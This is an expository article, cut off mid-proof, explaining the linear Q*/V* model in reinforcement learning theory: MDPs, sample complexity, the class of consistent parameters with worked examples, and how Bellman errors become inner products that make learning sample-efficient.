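# Linear Q* and V* in Markov decision processes: the assumption, its consistent parameters and what it buys in samples

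## Markov decision processes, optimal values and learning with features

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to act well over many steps in an environment whose rules the learner does not know at the start. Theorists study how much experience a learner needs before it can act nearly as well as possible. This is well understood for environments with few states. When there are too many states to visit, the learner has to generalise from the ones it has seen, and it can do so reliably only under some assumption about how states resemble one another. In 2021, Simon Du and co-authors proposed one such assumption, the linear Q*/V* model, in which two functions that describe the best achievable future reward are both linear in features the learner knows.

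### Episodes, policies and values

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use the episodic version, in which each episode lasts H steps and H is called the horizon. The first state, $s_1$, is drawn from a fixed distribution. At each step h the learner observes the state $s_h$, picks an action $a_h$, collects a random reward $r_h$ and moves to a random next state $s_{h+1}$. The Markov property means that the probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the step, the current state and the current action. The record of an episode, $s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, r_H$, is called a trajectory.

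A policy π is a rule that assigns to each step and state an action, or a probability for each action. Letting the rule depend on the whole history as well would gain nothing, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, note. Two functions measure how well a policy does from a given point onward:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'} \,\Big|\, s_h = s,\ a_h = a,\ \pi\Big], \qquad V_h^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h(s)}\big[Q_h^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

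The action-value function $Q^\pi$ is the expected reward still to come if the learner takes action a now and follows π afterwards. The value function $V^\pi$ is the same quantity when π chooses the current action too. Taking the maximum over all policies gives the optimal functions Q* and V*. Since the maximum is a separate one at each state, different states might seem to call for different policies. They do not. A single policy attains every maximum at once, because the tail of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from wherever the first steps happen to lead. Written out, this principle becomes the Bellman optimality equations:

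$$V_h^*(s) = \max_a Q_h^*(s,a), \qquad Q_h^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_h + V_{h+1}^*(s_{h+1}) \,\big|\, s_h = s,\ a_h = a\big],$$

with $V_{H+1}^* = 0$, since nothing follows the last step. Someone who knows the transition probabilities and rewards can solve these equations from the last step backwards, a procedure known as dynamic programming. Someone who knows only Q* can already act optimally, by picking at each state an action with the largest Q*.

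In a small example of the calculation with H = 2, the episode starts in state s, the second state is x or y, and the two actions are left and right.

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | left | 0 | x or y, probability 1/2 each | 0.55 |
| 1 | s | right | 0.2 | y | 0.5 |
| 2 | x | left | 0.8 | end | 0.8 |
| 2 | x | right | 0.2 | end | 0.2 |
| 2 | y | left | 0.1 | end | 0.1 |
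| 2 | y | right | 0.3 | end | 0.3 |

At step 2, Q* is the reward, so V*(x) = 0.8 and V*(y) = 0.3. At step 1, going left is worth 0 + ½·0.8 + ½·0.3 = 0.55 and going right is worth 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. So V*(s) = 0.55, and the best first action is left, even though its immediate reward is 0.

Now suppose the learner chooses its action at step 2 by tossing a coin. State x is then worth 0.5 on average and state y 0.2, so going left at step 1 yields 0.35 on average and going right yields 0.4. Going left is better under optimal play, but a learner that relies on its average returns before it has learned how to act at step 2 will conclude that going right is better.

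### What it costs to visit every state

A policy is ε-optimal if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Under the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, an algorithm outputs an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ after N(ε, δ) episodes (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). A problem's sample complexity is the number of episodes required to meet this guarantee, or the number of simulator queries if the learner has a simulator.

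The simplest algorithms are tabular, meaning they keep a separate estimate for each state and action. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, a tabular method can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can improve on this order in the worst case. With a million states, ten actions, twenty steps and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the formula gives 80 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, to find a policy within 1 of the optimum, which is 5% of the maximum total reward. Some problems have far more states. Jamieson's course lecture *Linear Function Approximation* puts the number of possible Atari screens at around $10^{60{,}000}$, and a robot arm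 with continuous joint positions has infinitely many states.

Learners usually handle large state spaces with features. A feature map φ turns each state-action pair into a vector φ(s,a) of d known numbers, and a second map ψ can do the same for states alone. In a video game, the numbers might be distances between objects or the output of a neural network trained beforehand. The learner then searches among linear functions w·φ(s,a), where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The unknown w has only d coordinates, however many states there are, and what the learner finds out about w at one state applies at all the others.

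In the example, suppose the four pairs of step 2 have the features (1, 0), (0, 0.5), (0, 0.25) and (0, 0.75), in the order of the table. A learner that has tried only left at x and right at y has measured 0.8 and 0.3. The first measurement fixes $w_1 = 0.8$ and the second fixes $w_2 = 0.3/0.75 = 0.4$. The learner can now correctly predict 0.2 for right at x and 0.1 for left at y without having tried either.

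With one feature per state-action pair, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere, every function of state-action pairs is linear, d equals SA, and the problem is tabular. The linearity assumption therefore restricts the problem only when the features are few or otherwise well structured. There can be infinitely many features if the feature vectors lie in a Hilbert space, which is a vector space with an inner product that defines lengths and angles. The space must also be complete, meaning that any sequence whose terms all eventually get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. One example is the space of infinite sequences of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. Linear functions w·φ are defined there as before, but d can no longer measure the difficulty of the problem.

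### Realisability, and why it settles less than it seems to

Realisability is the assumption that the true function belongs to the class the learner searches. Foster and Rakhlin distinguish three kinds of realisable class in reinforcement learning: a class of models that contains the true MDP, a class of action-value functions that contains Q*, and a class of policies that contains an optimal one. A class of the first kind yields one of the second, which yields one of the third, but the converses do not hold in general. In *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) state the assumption for linear Q*: at every step $h$ there is a vector $w_h^*$ with $Q_h^*(s,a) = w_h^* \cdot \phi(s,a)$ for all states and actions.

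In supervised learning, where the learner fits a function to labelled examples, realisability and a small class are enough. Linear regression is the standard example. Suppose each label is a linear function of d inputs plus noise of variance σ². *Minimax Linear Regression under the Quantile Risk* (El Hanchi, Maddison and Erdogdu, 2024) shows that the best achievable squared error, with probability 1 − δ, is of order $\sigma^2(d + \log(1/\delta))/n$ once the number of samples n is large enough for the inputs in question. A typical prediction error of ε corresponds to a squared error of ε², which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples, regardless of the number of possible inputs. If Q* is linear in d features, one would hope to learn it with about as many samples, perhaps multiplied by a few factors of H.

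A learner may need very many samples even when its class of candidate MDPs contains the true one. One example is a binary tree of depth H, in which each sequence of left and right choices leads to its own leaf, and exactly one of the $2^H$ leaves gives a slightly higher reward than the rest. The learner knows all this except which leaf it is, so its class is realisable and has $2^H$ members. In supervised learning the sample size would grow with the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to H. Here each episode ends at one leaf and gives no information about the others, so the learner has to try a large share of the $2^H$ paths. Foster and Rakhlin present a similar theorem, by Akshay Krishnamurthy and co-authors, about regret, which is the total reward lost over T episodes compared with always playing optimally. For certain classes of only S models, with S states and two actions,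 every algorithm's expected regret is at least of order $\sqrt{\min(S, 2^H)\,T}$, as long as this is below T.

The theorem does not settle the linear case, because a class of linear functions has far more structure than a list of unrelated trees. But regression relies on two things that a learner of Q* lacks.

One is a label. At the last step the observed reward is a fair, if noisy, measurement of Q*. At any earlier step, the sum of the rewards that follow is a measurement of $Q^\pi$ for whatever policy π the learner used afterwards, and the two-step example showed how misleading that can be: more episodes of coin-tossing would pin down 0.35 and 0.4 with ever greater precision, when the values wanted are 0.55 and 0.5. The obvious remedy is to work backwards, as in dynamic programming, and regress the quantity

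$$r_h + \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_{h+1}(s_{h+1}, a')$$

on φ(s_h, a_h), where $\hat{Q}_{h+1}$ is the estimate already made for the next step. If that estimate were exactly Q*, the average of these labels would be $Q_h^*$, which is linear by assumption. With a slightly wrong estimate the average is some other function, and nothing in the assumption makes that function linear in φ. Jamieson draws the consequence: least squares then carries a bias that no sample size removes, and the bias can compound over the H steps.

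Reinforcement learning also lacks a fixed distribution of inputs. The error bound for regression is an average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample, but in reinforcement learning the learner's actions determine which states it sees. A textbook example is the combination lock, a chain of states in which one action advances, the other ends the episode, and the only reward is at the far end. A learner that acts at random reaches the reward with probability $2^{-H}$, which for $H = 50$ is less than one in $10^{15}$. It will collect plenty of data about the first few states but none about the last.

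With features, what counts is which directions the data cover. Collect the feature vectors of the sample in the matrix $\Lambda = \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top$. Jamieson shows that when the labels are honest, the prediction error at a pair (s,a) is at most about

$$\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi(s,a)} \cdot \sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

The first factor is small only if the sample contains enough vectors that point along φ(s,a). A learner that can choose its inputs can keep this factor at most $\sqrt{d/n}$ at every state and action by spreading n samples suitably over at most d(d+1)/2 well-chosen state-action pairs. A learner that has to walk to each state first cannot choose its inputs freely. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) describe the difficulty as not knowing which distribution the agent should minimise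 its error on. The natural candidate is the distribution of states that a good policy visits, but the learner would need a good policy to sample from it.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that a learner can need exponentially many samples when linearity of Q* is the only assumption, so these obstacles are not just inconveniences for particular algorithms.

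### Three ways of getting data

The difficulty of a problem also depends on where the learner may collect samples. In online learning, the learner plays whole episodes. Each starts from a fixed or randomly drawn initial state, and the states that follow depend on the learner's actions and on chance. The learner can sample a state again only by reaching it again, which may never happen when there are many states. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Frozen Policy Iteration* that this can happen even when transitions are deterministic, because a random initial state may be enough to make every episode pass through new states. Algorithms that average many trials from the same state then cannot be used.

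A simulator relaxes this. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) defines global access as the setting where the learner receives the list of all states and their features in advance and can ask for a sample transition from any of them. Global access is convenient for theory but often hard to provide. *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* (Yin, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simulated robot arm that moves objects. A state is a list of positions, orientations and velocities, and a learner that fills in the list arbitrarily will often describe something physically impossible, such as two objects occupying the same space.

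Local access avoids the problem by allowing queries only at the initial state and at states that earlier queries returned. The learner sees the features of only those states. Most simulators can save and restore their state, which is enough to provide local access.

A learner with global access can do anything it could do with local access, so it never needs more queries. Online learning restricts where the learner can sample more than local access does, but an online learner may still know the features of every state in advance. Knowing the feature map and being able to jump to a state are separate advantages, and results often depend on which the learner has. In the tabular case a simulator hardly helps, since Zhang and colleagues note that even a learner free to query any state needs the same order of samples as an online learner. With features, however, Wang and colleagues give problems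 that take polynomially many samples with global access and exponentially many online. In these problems Q* is linear and the best action at every state beats the others by a fixed margin.

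## The model and its class of consistent parameters

When linearity of Q* is the only assumption, a learner can need exponentially many samples. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *Bilinear Classes*, keep that assumption and add one about V*. Their linear Q*/V* model uses both a map φ for state-action pairs, with values in a Hilbert space $\mathcal{V}_1$, and a map ψ for states, with values in a Hilbert space $\mathcal{V}_2$, which may be a different space. An MDP fits the model if, for every step h, there are vectors $w_h^* \in \mathcal{V}_1$ and $\theta_h^* \in \mathcal{V}_2$ such that

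$$Q_h^*(s,a) = w_h^* \cdot \phi(s,a) \quad\text{and}\quad V_h^*(s) = \theta_h^* \cdot \psi(s) \qquad \text{for all states } s \text{ and actions } a.$$

The learner knows φ and ψ but not $w_h^*$ or $\theta_h^*$. The transition probabilities and expected rewards can be arbitrary, as long as the resulting Q* and V* satisfy the two equations. The equations must hold at every state, including states that no policy reaches. A weaker version of the model, described in a later section, requires them only at reachable states.

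Linearity of V* is a separate assumption from linearity of Q*, even though V* is the maximum of Q* over actions, because a maximum of linear functions is usually not linear. For example, an episode might last one step, with a state s between 0 and 1 and two actions, where action 1 gives reward s and action 2 gives reward 1 − s. With the features φ(s,1) = (s, 0) and φ(s,2) = (0, 1 − s), Q* is linear with parameter w* = (1, 1). The optimal value is V*(s) = max(s, 1 − s), which falls from 1 to ½ and then rises back to 1. If ψ(s) = (s, 1 − s), every linear function of ψ(s) is a straight line in s, so V* is not linear in ψ and the problem does not fit the model. Linearity of V* does not imply linearity of Q* either, because V* does not determine the values of suboptimal actions.

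### The consistent class

The two unknown vectors depend on each other. Since V* is the maximum of Q*, the linear forms satisfy

$$\max_a\, w_h^* \cdot \phi(s,a) = \theta_h^* \cdot \psi(s) \qquad \text{for every state } s.$$

Du and colleagues therefore let the learner search only among pairs with this property:

$$\mathcal{H}_h = \Big\{ (w,\theta) \in \mathcal{V}_1 \times \mathcal{V}_2 \;:\; \max_a\, w \cdot \phi(s,a) = \theta \cdot \psi(s) \ \text{ for every state } s \Big\}.$$

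We call such pairs consistent. The true pair $(w_h^*, \theta_h^*)$ is consistent by the equation above. If redundant features let several pairs represent the same Q* and V*, all of those pairs are consistent.

The restriction is a special case of a general rule in Du and colleagues' framework. Each candidate in the framework has an action-value function and a value function, and they keep only candidates whose value function is the maximum of the action-value function over actions. Most learners satisfy this rule automatically because they compute the value function from the action-value function. In the linear Q*/V* model, the value function has its own parameters, and most choices of w and θ violate the rule.

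The definition of $\mathcal{H}_h$ uses the features φ and ψ but not the transition probabilities or rewards. The learner can therefore write down the class before collecting data, and two MDPs with the same features have the same class even if their rewards and transitions differ. Of the two Bellman optimality equations, V = max Q relates functions at the same step, so a learner that knows the features can impose it from the start. The other equation links one step to the next through the unknown rewards and transitions, so the learner needs data to test it. The proof that the model is learnable relies on this difference between the two equations.

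The two-step example of the previous section shows how much consistency can add. At step 2, the features of left and right were (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) at state x, and (0, 0.25) and (0, 0.75) at state y. With linearity of Q* alone, the learner needed a measurement at each state. Now add a state feature with a single coordinate, ψ(x) = 8 and ψ(y) = 3. Since V*(x) = 0.8 and V*(y) = 0.3, V* is linear in ψ with θ* = 0.1. Consistency at the two states means

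$$\max(w_1,\ 0.5\,w_2) = 8\theta, \qquad \max(0.25\,w_2,\ 0.75\,w_2) = 3\theta.$$

Suppose the learner tries only going right at y and measures 0.3. Then $w_2 = 0.4$, the equation for y gives θ = 0.1, and the equation for x becomes $\max(w_1, 0.2) = 0.8$, so $w_1 = 0.8$. The learner now knows the value of going left at x without having tried it.

Foster and Rakhlin define the class with w alone. In the letters used here (they swap w and θ), it is the set

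$$\Big\{ w \;:\; \text{there is a } \theta \text{ with } \max_a\, w \cdot \phi(s,a) = \theta \cdot \psi(s) \text{ for every state } s \Big\}.$$

The two forms are equivalent because θ matters only through the function θ·ψ, which w determines as the maximum of w·φ over actions. Both forms contain the same action-value functions, each with the same value function. If the vectors ψ(s) span $\mathcal{V}_2$ and $\mathcal{V}_2$ has finite dimension, w also determines θ.

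### An example where consistency excludes half the plane

Return to the features φ(s,1) = (s, 0), φ(s,2) = (0, 1 − s) and ψ(s) = (s, 1 − s), with s between 0 and 1. A vector w = (w₁, w₂) is consistent if some θ satisfies

$$\max\big(w_1 s,\ w_2 (1-s)\big) = \theta_1 s + \theta_2 (1-s) \qquad \text{for all } s \in [0,1].$$

The right-hand side can be any straight line. The left-hand side is the maximum of two straight lines, which is straight only if one line is at least as high as the other over the whole interval. Whether this happens depends on the signs of w₁ and w₂.

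| Signs of w | The maximum as a function of s | Consistent? | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ > 0, w₂ ≤ 0 | w₁s | yes | (w₁, 0) |
| w₁ ≤ 0, w₂ > 0 | w₂(1 − s) | yes | (0, w₂) |
| one is 0, the other is 0 or negative | 0 | yes | (0, 0) |
| both positive | falls from w₂, then rises to w₁ | no | none |
| both negative | falls from 0, then rises to 0 | no | none |

When w₁ and w₂ are both positive or both negative, the two lines cross at s = w₂/(w₁ + w₂), strictly between 0 and 1, and the maximum has a kink there. The consistent vectors are therefore exactly those with w₁w₂ ≤ 0. They fill two opposite quadrants of the plane, and the learner can rule out the other two without taking any samples.

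In this example, consistency also narrows down the optimal policy. If w₁ > 0 and w₂ ≤ 0, action 1 is optimal at every state, and in the opposite case action 2 is. The learner therefore knows in advance that at each step one action is best at every state, and only has to find out which. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Du and colleagues assume, Q* cannot be negative, so neither w₁ nor w₂ can be negative, which leaves only the vectors (c, 0) and (0, c) with c ≥ 0.

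The excluded share grows quickly with the number of actions. Let the state be a list of k proportions $s_1, \dots, s_k$ that add up to 1, let action i have the feature vector with $s_i$ in place i and zeros elsewhere, and let ψ(s) be the list itself. With k = 2 this is the example above. At the state where $s_i = 1$, consistency requires $\theta_i = \max(w_i, 0)$. If two coordinates of w are positive, θ·ψ(s) exceeds the maximum action value, $\max_i w_i s_i$, at any state where both of the corresponding proportions are positive. If all coordinates are negative, the maximum is negative wherever every proportion is positive, but θ·ψ(s) is 0. Apart from boundary cases in which some coordinate is 0, a consistent w therefore has exactly one positive coordinate. That leaves k of the $2^k$ possible sign patterns, or about 1% of the space when k = 10.

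To exclude anything, however, the learner has to know the features of the right states. Suppose that in the two-action example it knows the features only at s = 0 and s = 1. The equations at those states give θ₂ = max(w₂, 0) and θ₁ = max(w₁, 0), which is possible for every w, so nothing is excluded. Adding the state s = ½ gives the equation

$$\max(w_1, w_2) = \max(w_1, 0) + \max(w_2, 0),$$

which holds exactly when w₁w₂ ≤ 0. All of the exclusion comes from the states strictly between 0 and 1, and the learner might never visit any of them. In general the class has one equation per state, so writing it down takes the features of the whole state space. A learner that has a formula for φ and ψ can evaluate them anywhere. If it sees the features of a state only on arrival, it can impose only some of the equations and is left with a larger set of candidates.

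### An example where it excludes no w

Now keep the same states but let φ(s,1) = (s, 0), φ(s,2) = (0, s) and ψ(s) = s. Since s is never negative,

$$\max(w_1 s,\ w_2 s) = \max(w_1, w_2)\, s,$$

so every w is consistent, with θ = max(w₁, w₂). As before, the same action is best at every state, but now any linear Q* comes with a linear V*. Consistency still does something here, because it removes θ as a separate unknown. Of all the triples (w₁, w₂, θ), only those on the surface θ = max(w₁, w₂) remain.

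In the tabular case, φ has one indicator for each state-action pair and ψ has one for each state. Every w is then consistent with the θ whose entry for each state s is the largest entry of w among the state-action pairs at s. Every MDP with S states and A actions therefore fits the model with SA + S features.

A less extreme case is state aggregation. Suppose someone can sort the states into M groups so that states in the same group have the same Q* for each action. φ then has an indicator for each group-action pair, and ψ has one for each group. With a million states, 50 groups and ten actions, this takes 500 + 50 = 550 features, and again every w is consistent. If state-action pairs are grouped by their Q* values instead, Q* is still linear in M group indicators, but V*(s) is the largest value among the groups that occur at s, and which one is largest depends on the unknown w. A ψ that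 works for every w needs an indicator for each combination of groups that occurs at some state, and with enough actions there can be $2^M - 1$ such combinations. Du and colleagues list this kind of aggregation among the models their framework does not cover.

### Why the class is not convex

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In the example with two quadrants, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are consistent but their midpoint (½, ½) is not, so the set of consistent w is not convex. In the example where every w is consistent, the set of consistent w is the whole plane, which is convex, but the set of consistent pairs is not. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both paired with θ = 1, so the midpoint of the two pairs also has θ = 1, but the larger entry of its w is ½, so it is not consistent.

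The general structure is easiest to see by fixing a policy. Assume finitely many actions, and choose one action π(s) for each state. A pair for which π(s) attains the maximum at every state satisfies

$$w \cdot \phi(s,\pi(s)) = \theta \cdot \psi(s), \qquad w \cdot \phi(s,a) \le \theta \cdot \psi(s) \ \text{ for all } a.$$

For a fixed π, these conditions are linear in w and θ. Sums and non-negative multiples of solutions are also solutions, so the solutions form a convex cone. The consistent class is the union of these cones over all policies π, which need not be convex. The midpoint of two consistent pairs is consistent exactly when the pairs share a best action at every state. At a state where they share none, the maximum of the averaged action values is strictly below the average of the two maxima.

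With S states and A actions there are $A^S$ cones, which is more than a million for twenty states and two actions, though many may contain only the zero pair. Keeping only the inequalities $w \cdot \phi(s,a) \le \theta \cdot \psi(s)$ would give a single convex set, but that set also contains pairs whose state values far exceed their largest action values. The class itself is not convex, which is one reason searching it can take so much computation, as a later section discusses.

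### An assumption about features as well as the MDP

Whether an MDP is a linear Q*/V* model depends on the choice of φ and ψ, and every MDP is one for some choice. For example, let φ be the one-dimensional feature Q* and ψ the one-dimensional feature V*, and set w* = θ* = 1. (If features may not vary with the step, either the state has to include the step number or the features need H coordinates, one for each of $Q_1^*, \dots, Q_H^*$, with $w_h^*$ picking out the h-th.) Acting greedily with respect to this φ is optimal, so the learner has nothing left to learn, but whoever supplied the features must have solved the problem first. The state feature in the two-step example also contained part of the solution, since its values 8 and 3 encode that x is worth 8/3 as much as y.

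Careless choices of features fail in the opposite way, because φ and ψ have to suit each other as well as the MDP. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, there are at least as many states as φ and ψ have coordinates in total, and all the feature vectors are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. For each policy π, the equations $w \cdot \phi(s,\pi(s)) = \theta \cdot \psi(s)$, one for each state s, form a linear system with at least as many equations as unknowns, and with probability 1 its only solution is zero. Since there are finitely many policies, with probability 1 the class contains only the pair (0, 0), and the only MDPs that fit are those whose expected rewards are all zero.

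Adding features is a partial remedy. If an MDP fits the model, it still fits after someone appends coordinates to φ or ψ, because every consistent pair stays consistent with zeros as the new weights. But the class usually grows, so the learner has more candidates to tell apart. The practical question is whether someone who has not solved the MDP can find features rich enough to represent Q* and V* but few enough to learn with.

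### Steps, norms and stacked vectors

The features in the definition are the same at every step, but the parameters must vary because the reward still to come shrinks as the episode goes on. If every action gives reward 1 at every step, then $V_h^*(s) = H - h + 1$ at all states, and with the constant feature ψ(s) = 1 the parameter $\theta_h^*$ falls from H at the first step to 1 at the last. A full candidate is therefore a sequence of H consistent pairs, one for each step. Xiong, Wang and Yang (2023), in *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints*, write the class as a product of H factors. Since φ and ψ do not change with the step, all H factors are the same set, and consistency imposes no relation between the pair at one step and the pair at the next.

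The definition also doesn't bound the lengths of the vectors, but the sample complexity guarantee requires a bound. Du and colleagues assume that every consistent pair has length at most $B_W$ and that every feature vector φ(s,a), concatenated with any ψ(s′), has length at most $B_X$. Read literally, the assumption on pairs fails whenever the class contains anything besides (0, 0), because multiplying a consistent pair by a large positive number gives another consistent pair. In practice the learner needs to search only the part of the class inside a ball of radius $B_W$, which must be large enough to contain the true pair at every step. In the two-quadrant example with rewards between 0 and 1, the true w is (c, 0) or (0, c) with c at most H, and θ is the same vector, so $B_W = \sqrt{2}\,H$ is enough. There $B_X = \sqrt{2}$, since φ(s,a) and ψ(s′) each have length at most 1. Doubling all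 features and halving all parameters changes neither Q* nor V*, so only the product $B_X B_W$ matters. The guarantee depends on this product only logarithmically, so its exact value matters little.

Joining the vectors also turns the two feature maps into one. A learner that tests a candidate on an observed transition compares its prediction $w_h \cdot \phi(s_h,a_h)$ with the reward plus its prediction for the next state, $r_h + \theta_{h+1} \cdot \psi(s_{h+1})$. The difference is

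$$[\,w_h,\ -\theta_{h+1}\,] \cdot [\,\phi(s_h,a_h),\ \psi(s_{h+1})\,] - r_h,$$

where the brackets join two vectors end to end and the inner product is the sum of the inner products of the two parts. (Both Du and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues omit the minus sign in their stacked formulas. Restoring it does not change the length of any vector.) The difference is thus linear in a single unknown vector, which combines the Q* parameter of one step with the V* parameter of the next. If $\mathcal{V}_1$ has dimension $d_1$ and $\mathcal{V}_2$ has dimension $d_2$, the stacked vector has $d_1 + d_2$ coordinates, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Sample-Efficient Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, use this sum as the dimension d of the model.

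## Why both functions being linear makes learning possible

A candidate predicts the value of a state-action pair before each transition and the value of the next state after it. Du and colleagues prove that comparing the two predictions on average under a few well-chosen policies is enough to find a near-optimal policy. The number of policies needed grows with the number of features and steps but not with the number of states.

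A candidate $g$ is a sequence of consistent pairs $(w_h, \theta_h)$, one for each step, with $\theta_{H+1} = 0$ because the episode ends after step $H$. It predicts $Q_{h,g}(s,a) = w_h \cdot \phi(s,a)$ and $V_{h,g}(s) = \theta_h \cdot \psi(s)$. Its greedy policy $\pi_g$ picks an action with the largest predicted value at each state. The true parameters form the candidate $f^*$, whose greedy policy is optimal. Every episode starts in the same state $s_1$, and the expected reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

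### The Bellman error as an inner product

Suppose the learner runs the greedy policy of a candidate f and uses the episodes to check a candidate g, which may be f itself or any other. The average Bellman error of g at step h under $\pi_f$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_h(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\big[\,w_h \cdot \phi(s_h,a_h) - r_h - \theta_{h+1} \cdot \psi(s_{h+1})\,\big],$$

where $w_h$ and $\theta_{h+1}$ belong to g. The learner does not know the mean reward, but the Bellman optimality equation expresses it through the optimal values:

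$$\mathbb{E}[r_h \mid s_h,a_h] = Q_h^*(s_h,a_h) - \mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}^*(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h,a_h] = w_h^* \cdot \phi(s_h,a_h) - \mathbb{E}[\theta_{h+1}^* \cdot \psi(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h,a_h].$$

Substituting this for $r_h$ and collecting terms gives

$$\mathcal{E}_h(f,g) = \underbrace{[\,w_h - w_h^*,\ \theta_{h+1} - \theta_{h+1}^*\,]}_{u_h(g)} \cdot \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}[\,\phi(s_h,a_h),\ -\psi(s_{h+1})\,]}_{x_h(f)}.$$

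Moving the minus sign from the parameters to the features leaves the product unchanged. The vector $u_h(g)$ holds the candidate's errors and does not depend on the policy, while $x_h(f)$ holds the average features under the policy and does not depend on the candidate being tested. The transition probabilities enter only through $x_h(f)$, which has $d = d_1 + d_2$ coordinates regardless of the number of states.

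The derivation uses both linearity assumptions. Linearity of Q* lets us write $Q_h^*$ as $w_h^* \cdot \phi$, and linearity of V* lets us write $V_{h+1}^*$ as a linear function of its own parameters. With linearity of Q* alone, the second part of the error would be the average of $\max_a w_{h+1} \cdot \phi(s_{h+1},a) - \max_a w_{h+1}^* \cdot \phi(s_{h+1},a)$, which is not linear in the parameters.

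We can check this on the two-step example. We give the starting state s its own features, one indicator for each of its two actions and one for the state, so that a candidate's values $q_L$ and $q_R$ for going left and right at s are free weights. At step 2 the candidate's state values are 8θ at x and 3θ at y, and the true θ is 0.1. Going left earns nothing at step 1 and leads to x or y with equal probability, so the average next-state feature is 5.5. A candidate with $q_L = 0.7$ and θ = 0.12 therefore has a Bellman error of 0.7 − 0 − 5.5 · 0.12 = 0.04. The inner product, computed from the differences between the candidate's weights and the true ones, is the same: (0.7 − 0.55) − 5.5 · (0.12 − 0.1) = 0.15 − 0.11 = 0.04, where 0.55 is the true value of going left.

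The two mistakes nearly cancel here. With $q_L = 0.66$ they would cancel completely, and no amount of data from step 1 of this policy could distinguish the candidate from the truth. The error would still be detectable at step 2, where the candidate predicts 0.96 at x but the reward is 0.8.

### One batch tests every candidate

For a fixed policy and step, $x_h(f)$ is a single vector, and every candidate's error is its inner product with that vector. The learner can therefore run $\pi_f$ for m episodes and evaluate the whole class on the same data. It does not even have to keep the episodes. At each step it needs the average of the stacked features and the average reward, because a candidate's average error on the batch is

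$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}_h(f,g) = [\,w_h,\ \theta_{h+1}\,] \cdot \hat{x}_h(f) - \bar{r}_h.$$

Each batch thus gives one linear equation per step that the true parameters approximately satisfy. In the example, the batch collected by going left gives $q_L - 5.5\,\theta = 0$, and a batch collected by going right gives $q_R - 3\,\theta = 0.2$.

In the binary tree described earlier, the learner has to try a large share of the $2^H$ paths. A linear Q*/V* model may have as many paths, but the vectors $x_h(f)$ of all policies lie in a d-dimensional space. Once the learner has run d policies whose vectors at step $h$ are linearly independent, every other policy's equation at that step is a linear combination of theirs.

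These equations also don't need the labels that are missing in regression on Q*. The Bellman error of $f^*$ is 0 under every policy, so a candidate with a nonzero average error under even one policy is wrong. The converse is false because errors at different states can cancel in the average.

The averages must be accurate for all candidates at once. Du and colleagues show that, with high probability, no candidate's batch average differs from its true mean by more than $\varepsilon_m$, which is of order $H\sqrt{d/m}$ up to logarithmic factors. The factor $H$ comes from the fact that predicted values can be as large as $H$.

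The learner still lacks a way to choose the policies. It does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot compute $x_h(f)$ before running $\pi_f$ and cannot list d policies with independent vectors in advance.

### Why optimism finds the informative policies

Consider a candidate f that runs its own greedy policy. The value it predicts for the starting state exceeds the value its policy really achieves by exactly the sum of its Bellman errors:

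$$V_{1,f}(s_1) - V_1^{\pi_f}(s_1) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathcal{E}_h(f,f).$$

Chen and colleagues take this identity from work that Nan Jiang and co-authors published in 2017. To prove it, note that $\pi_f$ picks the action with the largest predicted value, so $Q_{h,f}(s_h,a_h) = \max_a Q_{h,f}(s_h,a)$. Consistency makes this maximum equal to $V_{h,f}(s_h)$. The sum of the errors is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(V_{h,f}(s_h) - V_{h+1,f}(s_{h+1})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big].$$

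The first sum telescopes to $V_{1,f}(s_1)$, since $V_{H+1,f} = 0$. The second sum is the policy's true value.

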